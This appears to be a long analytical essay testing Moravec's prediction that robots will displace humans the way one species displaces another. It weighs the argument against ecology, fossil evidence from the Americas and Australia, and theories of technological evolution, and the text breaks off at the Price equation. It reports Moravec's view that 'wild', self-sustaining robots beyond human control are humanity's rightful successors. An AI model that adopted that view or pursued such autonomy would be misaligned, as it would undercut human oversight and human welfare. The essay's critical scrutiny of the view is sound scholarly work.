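# Whether technology evolves by natural selection and could displace humans as one species displaces another

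## The argument that machines will displace humans as a superior species

Since the nineteenth century, writers have compared the improvement of machines with the evolution of living things. Some have predicted from this comparison that machines will one day displace humans, much as one species displaces another. They apply ideas from evolutionary biology, chiefly natural selection and competition between species, to things that people design, build and sell. People disagree about whether those ideas are valid for machines.

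Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the prediction its best-known modern form in *Robot* (1998). He based it on an episode in the history of mammals. In his account, the isthmus of Panama was under the sea ten million years ago, and South America was a continent of marsupials (mammals that typically carry their young in a pouch), including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals, whose young develop longer in the womb, came down from the north. Moravec wrote that their slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems were enough for them to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He drew the general rule that "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," and applied it to robots. The fossil record is less clear-cut than his account. One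 study reported by Courthouse News stresses that the northern carnivores were efficient predators, and preying on a rival species is different from outcompeting it.

Moravec argued that robots would displace humans through economic competition. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete, mainly with one another, for matter, energy and space, and would drive up the prices of all three. Humans would die out because they could no longer afford the necessities of life, even if no robot attacked them. Moravec thought this could be delayed, since real markets are not completely free and governments could tax robot labour and use the proceeds to keep humans in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

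The passage reached a wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) quoted Moravec at length and called the result "a textbook dystopia". The essay caused a stir, and in July Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that Joy had since taken his worries to Aspen Institute forums and to CNN.

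By then the idea was 137 years old. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist and who had been reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kind of life that was evolving far faster than animals or plants, and he predicted that they would succeed humans as the dominant beings on earth. He expected humans to survive as the machines' equivalent of horses and dogs, and probably to live better for it, since the machines would need attendants. He still ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

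It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he also answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce, pointing out that clover needs bees to reproduce. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin. Butler denied it, and in the preface to the second edition he described them, half in jest, as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

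### Heirs or rivals

Moravec and Joy agreed on much of the forecast but disagreed about whether to welcome it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the book, Moravec wrote that robots could displace humans "from existence" rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it alarmed many others because he considered the machines "our progeny". He thought humans should give them every advantage and then, as parents do, bow out after a comfortable retirement. He had held this view for at least a decade. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which robots carry on human culture without human genes, and human DNA has lost "the evolutionary race". On this view, knowledge and skill are what humans pass on, so a robot that has learned everything it knows from people is as much their descendant as a child is.

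When the journalist Charles Platt pressed him on the point in a 1995 interview, *Superhumanism*, Moravec denied that the arrival of superior robots would be a demise. He said it would no more mean human extinction than each new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

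Joy rejected the family comparison. Even if people copied their own minds into machines, he expected the result to be so unlike human life that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and he thought that people who planned a successor species were overrating their ability to design one. Self-replication alarmed him most, because a robot that builds robots can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

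Moravec's comparisons of robots to children and to the placental mammals of the north conflict. Those mammals were not the offspring of the southern marsupials, had learned nothing from them and did not support them in old age. The rising of the isthmus is therefore a good comparison for the arrival of robots only if robots are unlike children, and in that case the comfort that Moravec took from parenthood has no basis. His synopsis partly answers this by distinguishing "tame" machines, which people could induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint. But he added that the future belongs to the wild ones, and he gave no reason there to expect that they would keep their makers' values.

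### The first replies

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Moravec, Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and other speakers together at Stanford University for an event titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". Moravec used his talk, transcribed on organism.earth, partly to answer Joy's fear that small groups would misuse the new technologies. He gave the example of dynamite, which in effect reproduces itself because people pass on the knowledge of how to make explosives through books. Societies have nevertheless developed defences, he argued, much as animals developed immune systems in response to pathogens. He predicted that anyone who engineers a disease will face a thousand times as many people working against it.

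He then put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero". A firm that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of its competitors, and he recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from American industry in the 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were winning. This is decent evidence that competition pushes firms to automate. It is weaker evidence for the isthmus story, because the competitors are companies, with people on both sides. The losing firms went out of business and their workers lost jobs, but no human population declined because machines had outcompeted it.

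John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists" (2001). They argued that Joy had projected where the technologies would lead without considering how society would shape them. Governments, courts, markets and social movements redirect a technology as it develops, so nobody can predict its future from its technical promise alone. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until it met public resistance. This is a good reply to any claim of inevitability, but it doesn't show that society will succeed in redirecting a technology that is profitable and slow to cause harm.

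### Four premises

These exchanges went past one another partly because the prediction bundles several claims. It helps to set them apart:

1. Superior competitors eliminate inferior ones.
2. Machines vary, pass on their designs through copying, and undergo selection.
3. Machines will become superior to humans.
4. Humans and machines need the same resources.

A reader can accept any of these and doubt the others, and the prediction needs every one of them.

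The argument also depends on what "displace" means. Here it means that one population declines because another spreads, though not necessarily to extinction. Butler's humans lose their supremacy but not their numbers, so by this definition the machines master them without displacing them. In his synopsis, Moravec has robots displacing humans "from essential roles" in one sentence and from existence in the next. These outcomes are very different, because a worker who loses a job to a robot is still alive and may live well. To support such people, Moravec suggested in *The Age of Robots* (1993) taxing the robot industries and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The loss of work leads to a decline in population only if people also lose access to food, energy and land.

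**Superior competitors eliminate inferior ones.** The argument needs this premise because, without it, machines could evolve, surpass humans and want the same land, and humans might still live beside them in smaller numbers. Economists have a reason to doubt the premise in the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. James Miller applies the theory to robots in an argument presented by Econlib. Suppose robots make so much cake that one bottle of wine buys a thousand cakes. Humans can then profit by making wine. If the robots switch to wine, humans can profit by making cake. On this argument, there is always at least one good that humans can profitably produce.

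So superiority alone does not drive the weaker party out. But Miller's argument does not guarantee that the weaker party's income from wine will cover the rent on its vineyard. Moravec expected robots to bid up the price of what humans need to stay alive, so that humans would fail even though they still had something to sell.

**Machines vary, pass on their designs and undergo selection.** Natural selection changes a population when heritable differences between its members affect how many successors each leaves. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out its minimal requirements: members must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and different variants must survive or reproduce at different rates.

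Mosquitoes illustrate how the three conditions work together. As Joy mentions, campaigns to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT produced mosquitoes that resisted it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one mosquito in a thousand carries a gene for resistance, that each spraying kills nine-tenths of the ordinary mosquitoes and none of the resistant ones, and that all survivors breed equally well and pass on their type. At first there are 999 ordinary mosquitoes for each resistant one. Each generation of spraying divides that number by ten, to about 100, then 10, then 1, so half the population is resistant after three generations. This does not happen if any one condition is missing. If all the mosquitoes are alike, spraying only reduces their number. If resistance arises by chance and is not inherited, each generation starts again at one in a thousand. If the spray kills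 both types at the same rate, it does not change their proportions.

Fitness is the expected number of successors that an individual or a design leaves. Under the insecticide spray, a resistant mosquito has ten times the fitness of an ordinary one. Higher fitness does not imply greater worth. Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology whom Joy quotes, imagined tiny self-copying machines that reduce the living world to dust, and wrote that they might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable.

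Lewontin's conditions do not require genes or living tissue, so machines could in principle meet them. But selection among machines favours one robot design over another, as the spray favoured some mosquitoes over others, and does not by itself harm any other population. The mammals of North and South America had been under natural selection for millions of years before they met, and they met because the isthmus rose, not because of that selection.

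The prediction's comparison of machines with a species depends on selection. People could design a machine that took resources from humans without any evolution having occurred, but the outcome would then depend on what the designers chose to build and how many copies they chose to make. Moravec wanted selection in the argument because it would keep machines improving and spreading whatever anyone preferred. He told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people in the same way that natural evolution is". Yet in the same interview he said that people will either buy their housecleaning robot or not buy it. If buyers decide which robots the factories go on making, it is hard to see how progress is inflicted on them.

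**Machines will become superior to humans.** If they do not, the rule about superior competitors is no threat to humans. Moravec based his argument on computing power. In his 1993 article he compared the human retina with programs that detect edges and motion, estimated that the retina does a billion computations per second, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. He therefore expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot* for mathematicians, Case (2000) found little in the history of artificial intelligence to support the thesis but thought the defence of it worth pondering. He noted that the few surviving small robot firms each sold perhaps a dozen machines a year. This was a fair objection in 2000, though more to the predicted date than to the logic of the prediction.

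To displace humans, machines would have to be better at obtaining resources and turning them into more machines. Superiority at other tasks is not enough, since a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not reduce the number of grandmasters. It therefore matters whether the machines are tools or agents. A tool acts only when someone uses it and is copied only when someone decides to copy it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means. Moravec's first generation of robots, which run one fixed program at a time and have "the personality of a washing machine", are tools. His fourth-generation robots would be agents, able to accept an instruction such as "earn a living" or "make more robots" and work out the steps for themselves.

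Humans may keep control even of an agent, including how many copies of it exist. Moravec recognized this in the future he described to Platt, in which robots serve humans until a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running in space with nobody in charge. The robots become what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" only after that happens.

**Humans and machines need the same resources.** A superior species displaces another only if they compete for something both need, so a superior hawk does not displace trout. Drexler's artificial "plants" would crowd out real ones because both need sunlight and ground, and the northern mammals could starve the southern ones only where both ate the same food. Robots do not eat or breathe, but they need energy, materials and somewhere to operate. Moravec expected many of them to find these more cheaply in the asteroid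 belt, where there would be no rules about pollution or noise. Their superiority would not harm humans as long as they stayed there, but he expected them to want the Earth's matter too once they had used up the matter around them in space.

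## How one species displaces another, and what happened in the Americas

Moravec's rule that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors resembles competitive exclusion, a well-established principle in ecology. Under this principle, two species cannot live side by side indefinitely if both depend on the same limited resource. One species uses the resource better and spreads, while the other dies out or changes its way of life.

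The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause ran the classic experiments on competition between species in the 1930s, using the single-celled organism *Paramecium*. When he kept *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* in one tube on the same food, *P. aurelia* eliminated *P. caudatum*. When he kept *P. caudatum* with *P. bursaria*, both survived, because *P. bursaria* fed near the bottom of the tube and *P. caudatum* fed higher up, so they shared less of the food.

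### Competition in numbers

A pair of equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, shows why overlap matters so much:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (K1 − N1 − a12 N2) / K1

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (K2 − N2 − a21 N1) / K2

N1 and N2 are the population sizes of the two species, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. K1 is the carrying capacity of species 1, the number its surroundings can support when species 2 is absent. The growth rate r1 is how fast species 1 multiplies when it has plenty of room. The competition coefficient a12 is how much of what species 1 needs is used up by each member of species 2, relative to a member of species 1. If it is 0.9, each member of species 2 uses up nine-tenths as much as a member of species 1 does. The bracket is the room left for species 1 to grow.

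To find the outcome, let one species fill the habitat and then add a few members of the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that K1 is 1,000, K2 is 800 and a12 is 0.9. A full population of 800 members of species 2 takes up the room of 720 members of species 1. That leaves room for 280, so species 1 can always establish itself. Whether species 2 can do the same depends on a21, the effect of species 1 on species 2:

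- If a21 is 0.9, then 1,000 members of species 1 take up the room of 900 members of species 2. The habitat has room for only 800, so species 2 shrinks until it is gone.
- If a21 is 0.5, they take up the room of only 500. That leaves room for 300, species 2 grows, and the populations settle at about 509 of species 1 and 545 of species 2.

Species 1 has the higher carrying capacity by the same margin in both cases. It displaces species 2 completely in one case and coexists with a slightly larger population of species 2 in the other. The cases differ only in how much species 1 takes of the resources species 2 needs.

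In this example, species 2 survives whenever K2 is larger than a21 times K1. If the overlap is complete, so that both coefficients equal 1, the species with the larger carrying capacity excludes the other, however small the difference, and Moravec's slightly better metabolisms would be enough. If a21 is 0.5, species 1 can exclude species 2 only if its carrying capacity is above 1,600, twice that of species 2. The condition does not include growth rates, so faster multiplication brings the outcome sooner but does not change which species survives here.

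The inferior species can also win under these equations. A coefficient can exceed 1 if members of one species hamper the other more than they hamper each other, for instance by driving it away from food. If a12 is 1.5 and a21 is 0.9, 800 members of species 2 take up the room of 1,200 members of species 1, which is more room than the habitat has. Neither species can then enter a habitat that the other has filled, so whichever species arrived first keeps it, even if it has the lower carrying capacity.

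David Tilman, an American ecologist, argued that when a single resource limits two species, the better competitor is the one whose population can hold steady at the lowest level of that resource. It draws the resource down to that level, and its rival, which needs more, starves. Strength or intelligence helps only as far as it lowers the level a species needs. Moravec's robots would displace humans in much the same way, by bidding up the price of land and energy until humans could not pay.

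The equations leave out predators, diseases and changes in climate, any of which can wipe out a native species after a newcomer arrives. Moravec's example therefore supports his rule only if the northern mammals took the resources the southern mammals lived on.

### The meeting of the Americas

Moravec was describing what biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. His account gets the southern animals wrong. Besides marsupials, South America had sloths, armadillos, relatives of the guinea pig and several groups of hoofed mammals, all of them placentals like the mammals of the north. The southern animals most like deer or camels were also placentals, from an extinct order called the litopterns.

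In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted genera (groups of closely related species) from 2.6 million to 126,000 years ago, when the exchange was at its height. They listed five native southern groups with at least five genera each, about 65 genera in all, and all five groups were placental. If placental reproduction or metabolism had determined which mammals survived, these groups should have done well, yet the native hoofed mammals have died out entirely. More than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, live in the Americas today, and the Virginia opossum has spread as far north as Canada.

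The sparassodonts, South America's native meat-eating mammals, fit Moravec's story best. They were close relatives of marsupials, but not strictly marsupials themselves. They ranged from under 1 kilogram to about 150 kilograms, according to the 2018 study *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria) reveal non-analogue nature*. One of the last, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth. All are now extinct, and placental cats, dogs and weasels live where they did.

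The dates are also wrong. By most estimates, the land bridge was complete around 3 million years ago, and some animals crossed long before that, presumably over water. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, dates the first ground sloths in North America to about 9 million years ago and the first relative of the raccoon in South America to about 7.3 million. The exchange therefore lasted millions of years, whereas Moravec allowed a few thousand.

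The interchange may have begun earlier still. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records from 87 published studies of plants and animals crossing between the Americas. They concluded that crossings began sporadically 23 million years ago, became continuous from about 15 million, and grew more frequent as the climate cooled. The earliest date is doubtful. When a study dated a crossing only to the Miocene, the reviewers entered both the start and end of the Miocene as dates, and the Miocene began 23.03 million years ago. The link with cooling is also open to question, because younger rocks tend to preserve more fossils, and the climate cooled towards the present.

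Animals moved in both directions. Ground sloths did particularly well in the north, where Carrillo and colleagues counted nine genera of sloths and their relatives, five of armadillos and their relatives, and four of guinea pig relatives. Far more genera went south, 62 against 23 by their count, but the north had far more genera to begin with. In the groups they tabulated, the south had 32 immigrant genera for every hundred native to the north, and the north had 29 for every hundred native to the south. Their estimated crossing rates, 0.65 per million years southwards and 0.60 northwards, are too close to tell apart.

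The imbalance among living mammals depends on where the border between North and South America is drawn. Carrillo and colleagues report that 45 per cent of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants. Genera of southern origin make up 10 per cent of North America's total if Central America is excluded, but 37 per cent if it is included. In Panama, mammals of southern origin rose from 5 per cent of the fauna in the early Miocene to 57 per cent today. Southern mammals' success in the tropics is not explained by a general superiority of northern ones.

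### Why so many southern mammals died out

There was still a real asymmetry, which Carrillo's team set out to explain. Northern mammals might have crossed more often, or split into new genera faster after they arrived. Southern natives might have died out faster, or been fewer to begin with. The team used a Bayesian statistical model to estimate how often genera crossed, arose and went extinct, based on 19,878 fossil finds, 16,859 from the north and 3,019 from the south. The model corrects for collectors having found far more fossils in North America, and the team repeated the analysis a hundred times with different possible dates for each fossil.

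The study found no clear difference between northern and southern immigrants in how fast they crossed or formed new genera. But native genera died out faster in South America. In the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, their extinction rate was 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. At those rates, about 27 of every hundred southern genera disappear in a million years, compared with about 16 in the north. From the late Miocene to the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in the south and 25 per cent in the north. The larger loss in the south left fewer genera there that could migrate.

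Competition from the newcomers could explain the natives' extinction, but so could other causes. To have competed, natives and newcomers must have lived at the same time and eaten the same food. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011) checked this for the sparassodonts in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*. Earlier palaeontologists, including George Gaylord Simpson, had argued that placental carnivores outcompeted the sparassodonts, so Moravec was repeating a respectable view.

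Prevosti and colleagues compiled the fossil record of 58 sparassodont species and 82 kinds of placental carnivore. They estimated body size from the teeth and diet from the size of the grinding surface on a lower molar. Specialised meat-eaters such as cats have almost no grinding surface, while omnivores such as bears have a large one. The table gives their counts of species by geological stage, oldest first.

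| Stage | Fossil sites | Sparassodonts | Placental carnivores | Specialised meat-eaters among the placentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huayquerian (late Miocene) | 36 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Montehermosan | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chapadmalalan | 12 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Barrancalobian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vorohuean | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sanandresian | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ensenadan (early Pleistocene) | 13 | 0 | 19 | 12 |

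Competition with placental carnivores probably did not cause the sparassodonts' decline, although the counts show it beginning in the stage after the first placental carnivores appear. Those first arrivals were small omnivores related to raccoons, while about 91 per cent of sparassodonts were specialised meat-eaters, so the competition coefficients in the equations were probably low. Placental meat-eaters appeared too late to compete with the sparassodonts most like them. The first small one appears about 0.8 million years after the last small sparassodont, and the first large one, the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon*, appears 1.2 to 2 million years after *Thylacosmilus* died out.

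Gaps in the fossil record could create a false impression of this kind. Stages with more sites yield more species, and only six sites cover the three stages between the last sparassodonts and the Ensenadan. Prevosti and colleagues replied that collectors have searched the Chapadmalalan rocks for more than a century and found sparassodonts there but no cats. They added that the poorly sampled stages have yielded foxes and weasels but no *Smilodon*, which is usually a common fossil. This is a good argument, but most of the sites are in the south of the continent and cannot show what happened in the tropics.

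Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) found that the number of placental carnivores had no detectable effect on the rate at which sparassodont species arose or died out. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* lived. On a scale where 1 means identical ranges of climate, *Thylacosmilus* had an overlap of 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis* and 0.1 with *Smilodon populator*. No fossils of *S. fatalis* are known from Argentina, the only country where *Thylacosmilus* occurs. The climate comparison is weaker evidence than the dates because it is based on 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of its supposed rivals.

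#### Predators, climate and a meteorite

Several of the same researchers think predation explains this better than competition does. South American mammals had evolved without cats and dogs, and may have been poor at escaping them. *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals* (Faurby and Svenning, 2016) tested this by looking at the southern groups that settled in the north, where such predators were common. It used phylogenetic regression, a statistical method that accounts for the resemblance between related species due to common descent. Large animals and tree-dwellers, which are harder for predators to catch, had more success. For northern animals moving south, the risk of predation made no difference.

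The pattern appears only when the analysis includes extinct species, because most of the mammals that had moved north died out at the end of the Pleistocene. Faurby and Svenning think they probably died out because humans hunted them. The result fits predation better than competition, but it is a correlation. Large animals may have spread north for other reasons, such as their ability to travel further.

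Carrillo and colleagues also favour predation as an explanation for the decline of the native hoofed mammals. Two northern groups, carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals such as deer and camels, supplied more immigrants to the south than chance would predict. The northern hoofed mammals had evolved alongside those carnivores and may have been better at avoiding them than the native ones were.

Like competition, predation does not fit the dates well. The extinction rate of southern natives peaked in the Pliocene, when the known placental carnivores in South America were few and mostly omnivorous. In the early and middle Pleistocene, after large cats had arrived, the rate was 0.18, about the same as the 0.19 in North America. The periods are long and the fossil record is patchy, so some predators may have arrived earlier than their first known remains. But on the present evidence, northern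 predators do not explain most of the Pliocene losses. This objection applies less to Faurby and Svenning's result, which concerns animals that had to live among predators in the north.

Changes in the environment may explain more. About 3.3 million years ago, 37 per cent of the genera and 53 per cent of the species in the Pampas of Argentina died out. These extinctions occur just above a layer that records a meteorite impact, and the climate was also becoming cooler and drier. Prevosti's team attributed the end of the sparassodonts to a combination of causes, including changes in climate and the loss of prey, and noted that specialised meat-eaters are especially prone to extinction. In their account, the placental carnivores moved into a space that was already empty, which they call opportunistic replacement. *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, the researchers' summary of the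 2020 study for general readers in TheScienceBreaker, describes the cause of the southern extinctions as an open question.

Some of the most famous southern mammals were still living alongside northern ones more than two million years after the land bridge formed. The ground sloth *Megatherium*, the armoured *Glyptodon* and the hoofed *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia* survived until about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, according to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, a 2026 paper. Researchers attribute their extinction to human hunting, a changing climate or both, and still disagree about how much each contributed.

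The episode is therefore poor evidence for Moravec's rule. Most of the animals he thought had lost to better rivals had died out before those rivals arrived, and many southern placentals fared no better than the sparassodonts. This does not rule out a role for competition, because most of the detailed tests concern one group of predators, and fossils rarely show two animals competing for food.

### Australia

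Australia is a more recent case where marsupials did disappear after placental mammals arrived. Europeans brought cats with the first settlement in 1788 and released foxes for hunting in the nineteenth century. Woinarski, Burbidge and Harrison (2015), in *Ongoing unraveling of a continental fauna*, found that more than a tenth of the 273 land mammal species native only to Australia had died out in about two hundred years. Continental North America had lost one native land mammal since European settlement. They attributed the Australian extinctions mainly to predation by cats and foxes, together with changes in how often the land burned.

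Foxes prey on wallabies rather than compete with them. Many of the lost species were small plant-eaters, such as hare-wallabies, and foxes eat little of the same food. The losses were heaviest among ground-dwelling animals between about 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, which a cat or fox can easily kill. Several native rodents also died out, although they are placentals, like cats and foxes. The burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroos, vanished from the mainland but survived on islands that foxes had not reached.

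Biologists can observe competition directly in Australia. Prevosti and colleagues cite studies in which native marsupial predators ate some of the same food as introduced cats, foxes and dogs and were harmed as a result. Where people removed the introduced predators, native predators increased. But the effects of competition are hard to separate from those of killing, because large predators often attack smaller ones. Rabbits and sheep also compete with native plant-eaters for grazing.

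The thylacine, a striped, dog-sized marsupial predator, may be the best Australian candidate for competitive exclusion. It disappeared from the mainland about three thousand years ago, not long after the dingo arrived, but survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Dingoes and thylacines probably hunted some of the same prey. But the human population was also growing and the climate was changing, so researchers disagree about how much of the decline dingoes caused.

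Rabbits, another European import, made the foxes and cats more dangerous to Australia's marsupials. A predator with only one kind of prey usually goes hungry when that prey becomes scarce, which gives the survivors some relief. The foxes and cats could live on the abundant rabbits and go on killing marsupials whenever they met them, however rare the marsupials became.

People brought all of these animals to Australia, and in many places people also decided to fence foxes out or poison them. Because the marsupials did not meet superior rivals through the ordinary spread of species, Australia is a better model than Panama for harm that a third party introduces, but a worse one for species that meet without outside involvement.

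### How often newcomers win by competition

Similar losses have occurred outside Australia. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty et al., 2016) found that introduced mammalian predators had contributed to the extinction of 142 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, or 58 per cent of modern extinctions in those groups. Cats and rats did much of the damage, especially on islands. Many of these species had also lost habitat or been hunted, so predators were often only one of the causes.

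The effects of competition are easier to separate from those of predation in plants, which compete for light, water and ground. In *Species invasions and extinction*, Sax and Gaines (2008) found that on islands, introduced predators had exterminated many native animals, but competition from introduced plants had driven few native plants extinct. The number of plant species has roughly doubled on many oceanic islands because newcomers became established without eliminating the natives. If superior competitors nearly always eliminated inferior ones, the number of species should have stayed about the same.

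This evidence is not enough to dismiss competition, because counts of extinctions miss displacement that is slow or incomplete. Some native plants that survive today may be in a decline that will take centuries to finish. Competition can also greatly reduce a population without exterminating it.

The decline of the red squirrel in Britain shows how easily the effects of disease can be attributed to competition. The grey squirrel, brought from North America in the nineteenth century, has replaced the red across most of England and Wales. The two eat similar food, and greys have a competitive advantage in broadleaved woodland. Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom harms them but usually kills reds. Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, modelled the decline in Norfolk and found that competition alone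 could not account for its speed.

A slight advantage is a weaker reason to expect machines to displace humans than Moravec thought, because competitors that need only some of the same resources can often both persist. But a lack of competition would not be enough to keep humans safe. Foxes killed wallabies without competing for their food, and grey squirrels could infect red squirrels without being better at gathering nuts.

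### Parasites that do not spare their hosts

People are sometimes reassured by the idea that a parasite will not destroy the host it depends on. A parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live, so natural selection should favour milder strains. The usual example is myxomatosis, a viral disease that the Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Within a few years, less deadly strains became common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on. Rabbits also evolved resistance.

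The amphibian chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, is a strong counterexample. It infects the skin, through which amphibians take up water and salts, and severe infections upset their salt balance until the heart stops. Trade in live amphibians helped spread it around the world. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele and colleagues, 2019) attributed declines in at least 501 species to the disease and listed 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild. Only 12 per cent of the species that had declined showed signs of recovery. Lambert and colleagues (2020) objected that the evidence for many individual species was thin and hard to check. That is a reason for caution about the total, but the fungus can clearly destroy frog populations, since field biologists have watched them collapse within months of its arrival.

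The fungus can do this because it does not depend on any one species. American bullfrogs, for example, often carry it without becoming seriously ill, and they keep it circulating after more vulnerable frogs become too rare to sustain it. Its spores can also swim between hosts. Selection favours the strains that leave the most descendants, and a strain that thrives on bullfrogs loses little when it kills the last member of a rarer species nearby. A parasite's dependence on its hosts limits how deadly it becomes only when killing them reduces its spread. Even then, selection may favour a strain that kills many hosts if it infects enough new ones first.

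## How far technological change works by natural selection

The prediction that machines will displace humans also assumes that machines evolve, which means that they vary, pass on their designs and undergo selection. Hardly anyone disputes that machines change over time or that new ones resemble old ones, but people disagree about how much of the change comes from selection and how much from the machines' designers. If selection contributes little, evolutionary biology is of little use in predicting how machines will change.

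### Variation, heredity and adoption

Machines vary, as organisms do. The historian George Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), recalled Karl Marx's surprise that the workshops of Birmingham made five hundred kinds of hammer. But the variety comes from different sources. Genetic mutations are mostly copying errors that arise whether or not the organism needs them, while designers usually make a change for a reason. Niles Eldredge, an American palaeontologist who collects cornets (brass instruments similar to trumpets), called this "directed variation" in Barnet and Eldredge's *Material Cultural Evolution*, a 2004 interview. In his view, a designer imagines and selects a variant in a single act, whereas variation and selection are separate steps in nature. He could not name any copying mistake that had improved a cornet.

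Directed variation does not rule out natural selection in technology. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not specify where variation comes from.

Basalla argued that technology has a form of heredity, because every new artefact is based on something that already exists. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibre from its seeds, had a forerunner in a roller device that Indian workers had used for centuries. The predecessor can also be a plant, as with barbed wire, which imitated the thorny Osage orange hedges that American farmers planted as fences.

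An organism carries instructions for building another in its DNA, but a machine does not contain a complete set of instructions for building another machine. Drawings, patents, factory tools and trained workers hold them instead. One of the craftsmen who restored Eldredge's cornets had learned to make trumpets from sheet brass in a five-year apprenticeship at a German firm. Successive cornets are therefore copies of a design rather than parent and offspring, so a dent in one does not appear in the next, just as a child does not inherit a parent's scars. Butler answered the objection that machines need factories to copy them by pointing out that clover depends on bees to reproduce. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats viruses and chromosomes as "scaffolded" reproducers, which also depend on something else to copy them.

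An animal has one or two parents, nearly always from its own species, but a machine can have dozens from unrelated lines. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that inventors create new technologies mainly by combining existing ones, sometimes to exploit a newly understood natural effect. The inventors of the jet engine, for example, combined compressors, turbines and combustion chambers, which engineers already used for other purposes, rather than changing the piston engine in small steps.

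Combining parts can work without foresight. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak showed this in 2006 with a program that joined logic circuits at random, starting from one simple kind of gate. The program kept any circuit that met a need on a list better than earlier circuits did, and could then use it as a component of others. It eventually produced circuits that add eight-digit binary numbers, which random assembly from single gates would almost never have found. However, Arthur and Polak had written the list, and it included simpler tasks that served as steps toward harder ones.

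The last condition is that some designs leave more successors than others. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of industry on this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines for producing, pricing and investing, and these routines persist much as genes do. Firms with profitable routines expand, so more of the industry comes to follow their routines. Firms in trouble search for better routines and keep the ones they find. Nelson and Winter called the theory Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

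A technology's fitness is hard to measure because it is unclear what counts as a successor. Xerox built only about two thousand Alto computers in the 1970s and never marketed them commercially, yet most personal computers now have windows and a mouse pointer, as the Alto did. The Alto's fitness was low if measured by the number of machines built, but very high if measured by the number of later designs that drew on it. Either count is legitimate, but switching between them would make an argument about machines multiplying inconsistent.

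### How much of the change comes from selection

Technology meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does any population in which a heritable difference has even a slight effect on success. An equation that George Price, an American working in London, published in 1970 separates the contribution of selection from everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

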